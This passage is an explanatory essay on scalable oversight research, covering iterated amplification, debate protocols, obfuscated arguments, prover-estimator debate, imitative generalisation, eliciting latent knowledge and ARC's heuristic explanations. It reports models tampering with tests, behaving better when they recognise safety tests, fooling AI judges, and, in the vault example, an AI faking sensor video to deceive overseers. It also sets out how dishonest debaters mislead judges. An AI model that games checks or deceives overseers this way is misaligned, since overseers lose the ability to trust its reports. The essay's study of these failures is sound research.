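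Christiano's main answer was informed oversight. The overseer would be smarter than X and would also see how X reached its answers, for example through a second model that shares X's parameters and explains what X is doing. Hubinger later built the same requirement into both of his versions of the scheme. Christiano told Yudkowsky that if someone convinced him that either informed oversight or making models reliable was impossible, he would largely conclude that he was doomed. The plan therefore required interpretability from early on. Amplification can make the overseer smarter, but it doesn't give the overseer access to X's internals, and without that access the overseer could judge only X's answers, which a model with the wrong goal can get right.

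More recent evidence makes the requirement look more urgent. In 2025, researchers found that training language models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could lead them to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Some models rewarded for passing tests learned to tamper with the tests, and in some experiments they then misbehaved in other ways. In 2025 and 2026, developers also reported that some models sometimes recognised safety tests and behaved better when they did. These results show that good behaviour on the questions people check can be poor evidence of good behaviour on the rest. The argument for distillation depended on it being good evidence. However, none of the experiments used iterated amplification, several used a flawed training signal, and none showed a model imitating people faithfully throughout training while pursuing another goal.

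## Long arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even with an honest model and a careful person, iterated amplification requires people to trust a large tree of small steps after looking at only a few. H reads X's answers to a handful of subquestions, and nobody reads the steps those answers replace.

Debate relies on the same kind of trust, and researchers can test it with people before they train any models. In the version that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs split an answer into subclaims, pick one to dispute, and repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. If every claim splits in two and the debate goes ten levels down, the full argument has 1,024 small claims at the bottom, and the judge checks one. Checking one is enough if the honest debater can steer the judge to a false claim. If honest debaters often can't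 find the false claim, a person relying on iterated amplification has the same problem, without an opponent to warn them.

### Debates about physics

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported experiments with human debaters, in which one defended the right answer to a physics problem and the other a wrong one. The problems involved things like icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The first judges hired often paid little attention or reasoned poorly, so the researchers added a short test. They accepted people who got all five critical reasoning questions right but at least one easy physics question wrong, because they wanted judges who reasoned well but couldn't solve the problem themselves.

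Dishonest debaters found many ways to win under the original rules, and the researchers changed the rules each time:

| The trick | The new rule |
|---|---|
| Answering evasively and steering away from weak points | Each debater states a set of claims, and the next round is about one of them |
| Making true claims that mislead when put together | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
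| Using an ambiguous phrase and choosing its meaning later | The opponent can question a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement |
| Returning to the same question forever | A debater pays a small part of their score to choose the next topic |
| Overstating how certain something is | The score depends on how accurate the probabilities are, not on who wins |

The last change matters because an honest debater often isn't sure. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%, the dishonest debater will look more accurate than an honest one 98% of the time, so training debaters to win would teach them to be overconfident.

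The third rule, cross-examination, is harder to run with people, because nobody can save a copy of a person. The researchers let a teammate answer for the debater who had made the disputed statement. The teammate had seen the debate only up to that statement.

These rules dealt with the earlier tricks, but not with what Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, the wrong answer rests on a long chain of plausible steps, a few of which are false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater is sure the conclusion is wrong but can only say each step has a small chance of being false. The researchers thought they could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied. In their examples, finding the flaw seemed to require reading every step.

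They reported no win rates, and their evidence is a set of argument trees they wrote themselves. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes said they hadn't done this systematically. The examples show that such arguments are possible in ordinary language, but not how often a trained model would produce one.

### Building the argument

A debater can construct an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw will be. They pick a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would claim, and it should be substantial enough that assuming it when it is false makes the answer easy to support. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, and defends each of those claims the same way. After many repetitions,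 they are either defending something true or have made enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

A version in formal logic shows why the flaw is so hard to find. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that has an even chance of being true as far as anyone knows. The debater argues for F with two claims:

(1) A

(2) If A, then F

Suppose a false claim F is split into two claims, "A" and "if A, then F." Exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is too, and the second counts as true because logicians treat an "if" statement with a false first part as true. Nobody knows whether A is true, so nobody knows which claim to attack. A similar step splits each of these claims into two more, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

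Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a published number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that it has smaller prime factors, but nobody knows what they are. The honest debater says it has factors and presents the test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater chooses a number X and argues that no prime factor lies below X and none above it. The honest debater knows at least one of those claims is false, but not which one. If they could always tell, they could keep narrowing the range and find a factor after about a thousand rounds, which would break the code.

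The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that one of its steps must be wrong but they can't say which. If the judge picks steps to check, the honest ones will always be right and the dishonest ones almost always will be, so the two arguments look nearly identical.

The researchers didn't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that errors in a proof about a test are much easier to find than factors of a huge number, so failing to find an error is stronger evidence than failing to find factors. Honest and dishonest physics arguments didn't differ in such an obvious way, since the honest ones were also long and depended on many steps being right. One reader suggested debating whether an argument was of the suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but feared that experts' suspicion would often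 rest on a feel for physics problems that they couldn't justify to the judge.

### Twenty checks

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one. The judge would have to check 900 steps to have a 90% chance, which defeats the purpose of checking only a few.

If 10% of an argument's steps are false, checking 20 at random will find at least one false step about 88% of the time. Random checks therefore work well for arguments whose conclusions can be false only if many steps are false.

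The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because sound ones can look equally doubtful. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, its conclusion depends on every step being right, and errors are independent. Someone who is 99.9% confident in each step should be only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, confident in the conclusion. To be 90% confident in the conclusion, they would need to be about 99.99% confident in each step. In one of the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in the smallest claims to favour the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

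Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to hold despite a few. A debate might let a judge trust an argument too long to read, but only if the argument is small compared with the computation that goes into training. They believed many important decisions can't be justified with such arguments. Christiano's work on what models know but can't explain step by step grew partly out of this conclusion.

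They also expressed the loss in terms of complexity theory. The 2018 debate paper showed that debate could in principle settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes. Cross-examination raised this to NEXP, where a "yes" answer may need an exponentially long proof. Both results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know where the flaw was. If the debaters can do only a feasible amount of computation, the class shrinks to MA, the problems where a "yes" answer has a proof short enough to write out in full, and a checker who may make random choices can check it in a feasible time with a small chance of error.

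At that point debate adds little, since the debaters could write down their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a person could check every step. A reader proposed a similar method in which each debater writes out a full argument and the other quotes the unsupported parts. Barnes said this was close to how she expected people to run debates in practice, but that it works only when the argument is short enough to write down.

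### The same problem without an opponent

In a comment on the post, Barnes said that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in iterated amplification is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer.

For example, suppose H wants to know whether RSA-2048 has prime factors, and asks X whether each of a thousand ranges contains one. X can't find factors, but "no" is a good guess for any one range. H combines the thousand plausible answers correctly, but the resulting conclusion that the number has no factors is false. A different H asks X to check each step of the proof that a primality test is reliable, and reaches the right answer. In both cases H has a sensible plan and a list of confident replies. Barnes said that people can't always tell the two cases apart without unpacking the whole tree, which distillation is supposed to avoid.

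The card puzzle doesn't have this problem, because X learns to handle six shuffles before anyone relies on it for 13. For a real task, H may ask a question X didn't learn to answer in any earlier round. X could output "I don't know", but H would then have to decide what to do with a thousand answers that are each 99.9% certain. If H takes the uncertainty seriously, the sound decomposition fails along with the bad one.

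The result in this example would be an accident, since nobody is trying to deceive anyone. The risk is greater when X proposes its own answers and learns from the combined system's ratings. Dai had warned that such training would find any weakness in the judge, and accepting obfuscated arguments is a large weakness.

Barnes planned to write a post about this problem. A later reader who couldn't find the post asked whether the problem was the main reason interest in iterated amplification seemed to have declined. It was at least a reason that applied to the whole strategy, whereas the disappointing trials with human participants might have reflected poor instructions or too little practice.

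### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) avoided the problem by giving up recursion. One AI writes out every step of its reasoning in a form that people can judge, and the other points to a step it considers wrong. The honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation even if its opponent uses exponentially more. But the written argument has to be complete, and it could be far longer than the reasoning the AI used. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives an example in which an AI's reasoning has 1,000 steps and each takes 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps, while a two-level recursive debate would need only about 2,000. Recursion loses this advantage when one of the first 1,000 steps is wrong and neither AI knows which.

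Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the recursion and changed what the second debater has to do. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and defends it. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find her mistake. He only has to say how likely each of her claims is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim in question is true.
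2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

In each round, Alice's score depends on the difference between Bob's earlier probability for a claim and the probability that his new estimates imply. If she correctly predicted the direction of the change, she gains an amount proportional to its size, and otherwise she loses that amount. In the last round, the person's judgment replaces Bob's new estimates. Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's.

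Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true. One is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she will be right nine times out of ten and gain 10 points each time, but the tenth time she will lose 90 points. She therefore gains nothing on average, and Bob has beaten the obfuscated argument without finding the flaw.

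Now suppose Alice is honest and all ten subclaims are true. Bob can give the same estimates. Alice can say "too low" and be right every time, but she gains only 10 points, and she has already lost the whole opening prize to Bob's false estimate of the main claim. The protocol deals with this by making each round worth more than the one before, and here each would need to be worth ten times as much. After three rounds of splitting, the opening prize would be only 1/10,000 of the final one, and training would need thousands of debates to distinguish an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

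### Stable arguments

The required increase depends on what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Smaller values of ρ are better. If the conclusion requires ten subclaims to all be true, ρ is 10. This is because when exactly one of them is false, chosen at random, each has a 10% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certain to be wrong.

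Cumulative evidence can be much more stable. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of them do. Someone would have to overturn two of the eight to remove the majority. If they chose the two at random, each of the eight would have a one in four chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4. With three rounds of splitting, the opening prize would be 1/256 of the final one.

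The main theorem shows that if Alice is honest, can answer all her own subclaims and has a stable way to split the problem, she can guarantee an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of rounds of splitting. If she is dishonest, Bob can keep her average reward close to that amount multiplied by the fraction of her answers that are correct. Training that reaches an equilibrium in which Bob always responds well to Alice's current strategy should therefore make her answer almost all questions correctly.

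The second part holds even if her argument is unstable. The protocol then rejects the argument, whether or not its conclusion is true.

Bob's strategy needs computation "comparable" to Alice's, but the proof's bound grows with the number of subclaims q as 2^(3q). This is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split problems into very few parts at a time. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody can run it. Ordinary training would have to find the strategy some other way. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three of the paper's current authors found and fixed the error.

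Barnes commented on the result under Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). She was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. She had always seen the problem as telling good long arguments from bad ones, since anyone can avoid being fooled by refusing to trust any argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the protocol didn't solve the examples in her original post. Its condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof in which every step must be right.

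Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, wondered why she thought this, since the result should significantly shift the thinking of people who hadn't already realised that only honest arguments were at risk. Both views are reasonable. The protocol replaces the danger of accepting false answers with the danger of rejecting true ones, which makes it safer. But a method that rejects many true answers gives a poor training signal, and developers would be tempted to use a less cautious one. Christiano's own standard also requires the method to be competitive.

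How often it would reject them depends on whether important questions have stable arguments, which Irving agreed was still open. Brown-Cohen and Irving can use a kind of majority vote to construct a stable argument whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence. This has the same weakness as voting among copies of Hugh, since someone has to know that the evidence is independent. A forecast of tram ridership might have several independent sources, such as surveys, similar lines in other cities and current bus use. A claim that a large program has no security holes usually can't be supported this way, because one bad line is enough to create a hole. The researchers suggest that AIs could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and save debate for questions that depend on uncertain evidence.

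Barnes conceded that her human debaters might have done better with independent lines of evidence. She also suggested another possible solution, a protocol that could tell whether a debate follows the debaters' own understanding of the question. When it does, they could easily identify the branch containing any flaw. Such a protocol would accept some long and delicate arguments that prover-estimator debate rejects. In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proposed a further protocol and still described the 2025 prover-estimator protocol as avoiding the problem only for sufficiently stable decompositions.

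### Training models to debate

Irving thought that most experiments since 2020 had been too small to detect obfuscated arguments. The first attempt to train models with the new protocol didn't detect them either. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained two copies of a small language model, one as prover and one as estimator, on questions about passages several thousand words long. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Larger versions of the model did no better. In one transcript, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability of about 50%.

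Guan and Hou's results don't establish their claim that the failure comes from a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn, and not just from scale. The prover hardly changed in training, so they never saw how a capable prover would behave, and they list small models, shallow trees and noisy judgments among the likely causes. They also didn't test the protocol on arguments with hidden flaws. The study does show that, at least for small models, a strategy that is guaranteed to exist can be hard to find in training.

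Simpler debates have worked better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain in judges' accuracy from training models to debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge* compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for its answer, on code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped specifically when the judge, a weaker model, was above a certain level of ability.

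In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers tested debate as a way to train models on competition mathematics, using reinforcement learning in which an AI supplies the ratings (RLAIF). One model proposed a solution, a second criticised it, and a third judged. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy rose briefly and then fell while its rewards kept rising. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's summary, adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy without it and the best accuracy from training on the correct answers.

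These debates don't split a problem into a deep tree, so they provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. The critic used a much cruder tactic, writing in capitals, announcing catastrophic flaws and demanding that the judge reject the solution. In early runs with no limit on reply length, it fooled the judge so often that the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then set a limit, which is 150 words in one of their prompts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that such a limit may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

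## Knowledge that subquestions do not reach

Some knowledge is hard to explain even without a word limit. Training gives a model most of its knowledge by adjusting its parameters over huge amounts of data, and a person asking subquestions may have no way to reconstruct that knowledge. Christiano gave this objection to iterated amplification the most weight.

### A corpus nobody has read

His example was translation. Suppose a model learns a language from ten billion words of text that no person has read. One person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 76 years to read it. In a tree, copies of Hugh at the bottom could each read 1,000 words and report how the words are used, and the copies above them would merge the reports in pairs until Hugh received an account of the whole language.

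The problem arises when X has to replace the tree. In the card puzzle, X's input included the whole list of 64 moves. The corpus is far too long to include, so X would have to memorise the reports or work them out again for each question. If each copy at the bottom wrote 200 words, their ten million reports alone would come to two billion words. Working the reports out again would mean going back through the corpus for every sentence to be translated. Christiano thought the reports would be too large to memorise and would take too much computation to work out again.

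Shorter reports would leave out too much. A translator needs thousands of small facts, such as that a certain verb sounds rude when said to an older person, and the evidence for each may be a few scattered sentences.

Ordinary training avoids the problem because it doesn't require written findings. Each sentence changes the parameters slightly, and the trained model ends up with the skill but no record of the evidence for it. Developers could train X on the corpus this way and use iterated amplification for everything else, but then X would know a language that H didn't. If X mistranslated a clause in a contract, H could only ask other copies of X about it.

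### How Christiano changed his mind

A reader of Christiano's March 2021 account of his research methodology asked how he knew when a possible failure was serious enough to send him back to designing algorithms. He replied in a comment that it doesn't take much, because he treats a story about how a method could fail as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. By that standard, iterated amplification had never been free of plausible failure stories. His optimism perhaps peaked in the middle of writing his post on ALBA, a 2016 version of the scheme, and by the time he finished the post he basically had a story about how the scheme could fail.

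Even so, until mid-2017 he thought it plausible that something like iterated amplification would work without too many big changes, though he called this a bit of a simplification. His earliest memory of discussing the translation example was from a workshop that he thought was in 2016. At the time, he thought the learning might happen inside the tree, which left the large problem of keeping the system aligned while it learned. Around then, he also began to think amplification could at best supply an "enlightened prior", meaning a wise set of starting beliefs and a sensible way of updating them on evidence.

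Christiano also moved to applied work in 2016, which he said was a large part of why his views stopped changing so quickly. By early 2018 he thought the scheme needed "more fundamental extra ingredients". He discussed this with people at OpenAI, mainly Geoffrey Irving, who he thought was never as worried. Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice, while Christiano was concerned with the worst case. Christiano said the problems had been hard to see earlier partly because he had only a vague idea of what a safe system would require, and he had to work through many examples before he felt sure.

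Disappointing trials with people can't explain the change, because Ought's relay began in September 2018, after he had decided that the method lacked something basic. The paper on the five puzzles, on which he was first author, came out that October, months after his decision.

He hadn't abandoned the method, though. He denied that he was returning to theory because he thought the algorithms weren't ready, and said he had left theory only to help get applied work going. He didn't think it was "super obvious" that learning inside the tree couldn't work, and admitted that even in 2021 he and his colleagues hadn't written up very clean arguments against it. He added that very large trees would probably fail because of obfuscated arguments, even if a model could memorise them. The translation objection is therefore a plausible argument about the resources needed, and its strength depends on how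 far the findings could be compressed, which he did not estimate.

### What the overseer cannot find out

In 2020 Christiano described a more general version of the problem, which he called inaccessible information. Information is accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right would also supply it. For example, people can check a prediction of what Alice will say, but not a claim about what she is thinking. A model may need a detailed picture of her thoughts to predict her words, yet be unable to describe them. It is also easier to check what a bank statement shows than who really controls the account.

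Christiano thought this would become dangerous if people cared about inaccessible facts, ignoring them were a serious disadvantage, and some AIs could use them to gain influence. He compared the disadvantage to running a company entirely by A/B tests, experiments that compare two versions of something on an easily measured result. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience, and it would make no research progress.

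To train an AI to help people flourish, developers need access to one particular quantity, how well things are really going. But an AI could become dangerous by pursuing any accessible long-term goal that gaining influence would help it achieve.

Amplification was supposed to close this gap, because H's knowledge grows along with X's. In his work on ascription universality, Christiano explained that closing it would require the overseer to know whatever the model knows. A little more precisely, under any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to the model, someone who already has the overseer's opinion should have no reason to change their mind on hearing the model's. Translation fails this test, because X's opinion of a sentence is informative regardless of what H has worked out.

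Christiano concluded that amplification or debate probably couldn't solve alignment on its own, because the tree would never produce some knowledge, so the distilled model would never have it. In the same post he still called iterated amplification "by far our best concrete alignment strategy to scale up". He didn't think any rival approach did better on inaccessible information, at least in theory. One reviewer was more pessimistic and expected that any way of getting at such knowledge would either create a new vulnerability for attackers to exploit or make the system less capable.

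### Finding the right notes

About a month later, Christiano proposed a fix that he called learning the prior, later known as imitative generalisation. A computer would learn from the data, but people would decide what counts as a sensible lesson.

Suppose D is a set of past forecasting questions with known answers, and D′ is a set of questions about the coming years. If D were small, a person could study it and then make the forecasts. If D has billions of entries, nobody can. Christiano's proposal was to search for the few pages of background notes, z, that would help a person most. The notes might describe some ways to extrapolate trends and give a range for how many people each carrier of a disease infects. The search looks for the z that maximises

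log prior(z) + Σ log p(y | x, z)

The sum covers every question x in D and its answer y. People judge prior(z), how plausible the notes z are before seeing the data, and p(y | x, z), how likely the answer y is if the notes are true. Models learn to predict both judgments, so the search can run without asking people each time. No person has to think about more than one question at once.

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Barnes (2021) explained the method with photographs of dogs. All the huskies in D are standing on snow, but some of those in D′ are on grass. A network trained on D might learn what a husky looks like, or it might learn that a picture with many white pixels at the bottom shows a husky, since both rules fit D.

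Suppose D has 100 photographs, and people following either rule would give each correct label a probability of 90%. Suppose they also think the sensible rule has a one in a thousand chance of being the right account of huskies, and the snow rule one in a million. With logarithms to base 10, the scores are:

| Notes | log prior | Fit to the photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a big, fluffy dog rather like a wolf | −3 | −4.6 | −7.6 |
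| A husky is any dog standing on snow | −6 | −4.6 | −10.6 |

The sensible notes are selected, and people use them to label a random sample of photographs from D′. A final model then learns to copy those labels. Because that model only has to handle the kind of photograph it trained on, the step from snow to grass depends on human judgment and not on whichever rule the network happened to find first.

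Human judgment has a limited effect on this sum. If the snow rule gave each correct label a probability of 99%, its fit would improve to −0.4 and its total to −6.4, and it would win. The evidence counts for more with each photograph, while the prior's contribution stays the same, so people's common sense mostly decides between rules that fit the photographs almost equally well.

The notes in this example would fit on a page. For translation, z would need a dictionary, a grammar and a vast number of notes on usage. Christiano allowed that z might be trillions of words long, perhaps many times larger than the model that uses it. Nobody could read it, and finding a good z of that length is also difficult, because text can't be improved by the small numerical adjustments that train a network.

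He proposed that people consult z through amplification or debate. Two models could argue about what to predict if everything in z were true, quoting short passages to the judge. Another model would supply the passages on request, so z would never exist in full. The repair therefore depends on amplification or debate working, and makes their task slightly harder. But z stores what was learned from the data. Without it, a debate about one sentence might have to go back to the whole corpus whenever a question of usage came up.

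Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes suggested that z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its units detect, such as dogs' ears. A blind person could then identify breeds by asking which detectors were active, without working through the image pixel by pixel. But the notes might be wrong. A snow detector labelled as a husky detector would fit D perfectly, and people would have to notice that it ignored ears, tail and coat, which requires much the same skill as interpretability.

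Imitative generalisation doesn't rule out inner misalignment, which *Notes on Learning the Prior* lists as another of Christiano's reasons for distrusting what networks learn by default. Christiano acknowledged that rare failures would still need some other remedy. The scheme also had many practical difficulties, and Barnes called it more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

### The diamond in the vault

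Christiano then left OpenAI and founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). In ARC's first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked whether the gap would remain even if amplification, debate and imitative generalisation all worked as intended.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might stop a thief, but others might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera and produce a video that looks just as good. To predict that video, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. That information is its latent knowledge, which it uses but doesn't report.

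The obvious remedy is to attach a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers can train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened. They hope it will keep answering truthfully in harder cases.

Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. The two give identical answers on the easy cases, so the training score can't distinguish them. If the human labels contain mistakes, the simulator scores better because it copies them. Once the AI learns tricks that people can't see, the translator reports the tricks, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

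ARC looked for a solution through a game in which one side, the builder, proposes a training strategy and the other, the breaker, describes a situation in which it would fail. Several rounds of the game dealt with better training data:

| Builder's proposal | Breaker's reply |
|---|---|
| A trusted person runs the vault, tries to fool the others, and labels what really happened | The reporter could imitate an extremely thorough observer, who would still miss tricks that depend on facts people don't know |
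| Assistants trained by amplification or debate first teach people as much as possible | Ordinary training may discover some facts more cheaply than any process that has to explain them |
| Imitative generalisation finds the best beliefs for people to adopt | Those beliefs may not include anything that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber" |

ARC's objection to amplification generalizes the translation objection. ARC compared the cost of training a more powerful version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with that of training a model that could break down and explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could easily cost much more, which would make it uncompetitive. The people supervising the vault would therefore be limited to the understanding their budget allowed.

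The last reply raises a different difficulty. An AI might predict the world extremely well using concepts that have no simple relation to human ones. If it kept track only of atoms, someone would still have to say which arrangements of atoms count as the diamond being in the room. The Alignment Research Center described this mapping between the AI's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty in its announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*.

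Since data alone couldn't settle the matter, ARC also tried penalising features that only a simulator should have. One idea was for training to favour reporters that use only the early stages of the predictor's work. The predictor works out the theft before it works out the video, so a translator could answer earlier than a simulator, which needs the finished video. But suppose a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera has been tampered with, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, while the theft is still uncertain. A reporter that answers according to what people will believe can then answer first.

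The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas, explaining in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it could describe a failure for every strategy it had thought of so far. According to *ELK prize results*, one suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, since a simulator's answers needn't. ARC replied that a simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories consistent with the video.

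Because any conceivable failure counts as a win for the breaker, however unlikely, the results give little evidence about how often amplification would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues wrote that if someone handed them a powerful AI without warning, they would push iterated amplification and debate as far as they could to improve human understanding, and would train many different reporters and listen to any that reported tampering. They also called it only plausible that ordinary training can outpace explanation and allowed that someone might show otherwise, so the claim is no better established here than it was for translation.

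### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later took a different route to the same problem. It describes its current research as theoretical work on producing formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour. These explanations show how a network's parameters lead to some feature of its outputs, precisely enough for an algorithm to use them.

These explanations are less strict than proofs. A proof that a network is accurate must bound every possible source of error, and these bounds add up, leaving a very weak guarantee. The Alignment Research Center's heuristic explanations estimate the errors instead, and assume by default that the network has no hidden part working against the ones already found. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* tests this on a small network that picks the largest of several numbers, and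 reports estimates much closer to the network's true accuracy than the lower bounds from proofs.

In the vault example, developers could detect possible tampering without translating the predictor's concepts. Suppose their explanation for why the camera normally shows a diamond is that there is one in the vault. If that explanation no longer accounts for the video predicted for a plan the AI proposes, they have reason to suspect tampering. Researchers call this approach mechanistic anomaly detection.

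By 2025 the group had a more limited target. *Heuristic explanations* describes a search for methods that predict properties of a network's outputs and are certifiably at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs. If such methods worked for properties that matter to safety, they might help with the rare failures that testing misses. The programme had an estimated staff of one to ten.

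The explanations may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, but that doesn't matter for ARC's purpose because an algorithm will process them. In HCH, by contrast, people were meant to trust an answer because a sensible person had considered every part of it. ARC's approach also removes the need for the overseer to learn what the model knows, a step that iterated amplification could not get past because of the translation problem.

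Christiano has since returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he said he would spend most of the next six months finding such explanations and using them to detect and correct misalignment, which he called "an ambitious bet".

A critic of the programme couldn't see how an explanation of limited size could cover any hidden scheming by the model without wasting space on the countless other things that, like scheming, add nothing to the model's performance. One defender at ARC was counting less on the full plan than on an intermediate result, a formal theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. Another, who had recently returned to ARC, wrote that the group had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025, but didn't know whether the critic would find them more comforting.

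## Language models and the cost of decomposition

In Christiano's translation example, a hypothetical model learns a language from billions of words nobody has read. Large language models such as GPT-3 acquired most of their knowledge in roughly this way. During pretraining, a model learns to predict each next word in an enormous amount of human writing. The right answer is the word that actually comes next in the text, so nobody has to write or rate answers.

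This removed one of the reasons for iterated amplification, which was supposed to make models capable as well as safe. In the 2018 puzzles, X started with random replies and gained all its skill from the answers it was trained on. A pretrained language model can give some sensible answers about bus ridership or construction costs before any amplification.

Developers then found another way to improve models. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek released reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Much of their training is reinforcement learning on problems whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. Supervising work that no program can check remained a problem, but by then developers had much cheaper ways to make models more capable.

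### The price of a training signal

| Method | What one training signal takes | What the designers must prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next word of an existing text | A very large collection of text |
| RLHF | One rating, usually from the reward model | Prompts, and enough human ratings to train the reward model |
| Automatic checking | One run of a test, or one comparison with a known answer | Problems that a program can check |
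| Iterated amplification | Several calls to the model, plus splitting the question and combining the replies | Questions at every level of difficulty, and examples of people splitting them |

Suppose one call to a model costs a cent. An amplified answer that uses ten calls costs ten cents, while having the model answer directly and testing that answer costs little more than one cent. Christiano had considered even a tenfold slowdown almost hopeless for a method that has to compete. In the 2018 experiments, producing the examples only doubled the total computation, but those puzzles needed few calls and very small models.

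The question set probably takes more work to produce, since nobody has a list of the subquestions people would ask about a transit system. Language models have made this easier because they can write subquestions, but someone still has to judge whether they are the right ones.

The comparison is unfair to iterated amplification in one respect. Automatic checks are cheap, but some tasks don't have them. Nobody can write a program that tests a transit plan, for example. Still, a developer with a limited budget will get more measurable progress per dollar from tasks that can be checked automatically.

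### A novel in two hundred pieces

OpenAI tried decomposition on summarising whole novels, a task that people can judge, but only slowly. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to do this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Christiano co-managed the team.

A worker took over 12 hours to read a book and more than an hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks the researchers used instead. In the time they spent producing about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons, workers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books. GPT-3 also couldn't read a novel in one go, since it could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time.

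A fixed program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until one summary was left, which usually took four rounds. Its input also included earlier summaries from the same level, to give later passages some context.

Workers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of model-written ones, and a reward model learned from the comparisons. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received, so nobody had to read the whole book. When workers judged several summaries of a passage together, a comparison took about two minutes, compared with six and a half to write a summary.

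Wu and colleagues described this as a version of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. They did not distil the whole tree into a model that could go straight from a book to its summary. Doing so would have required a much larger context (the text a model can take in at once) and saved little computation, since most of the work was in summarising the original passages.

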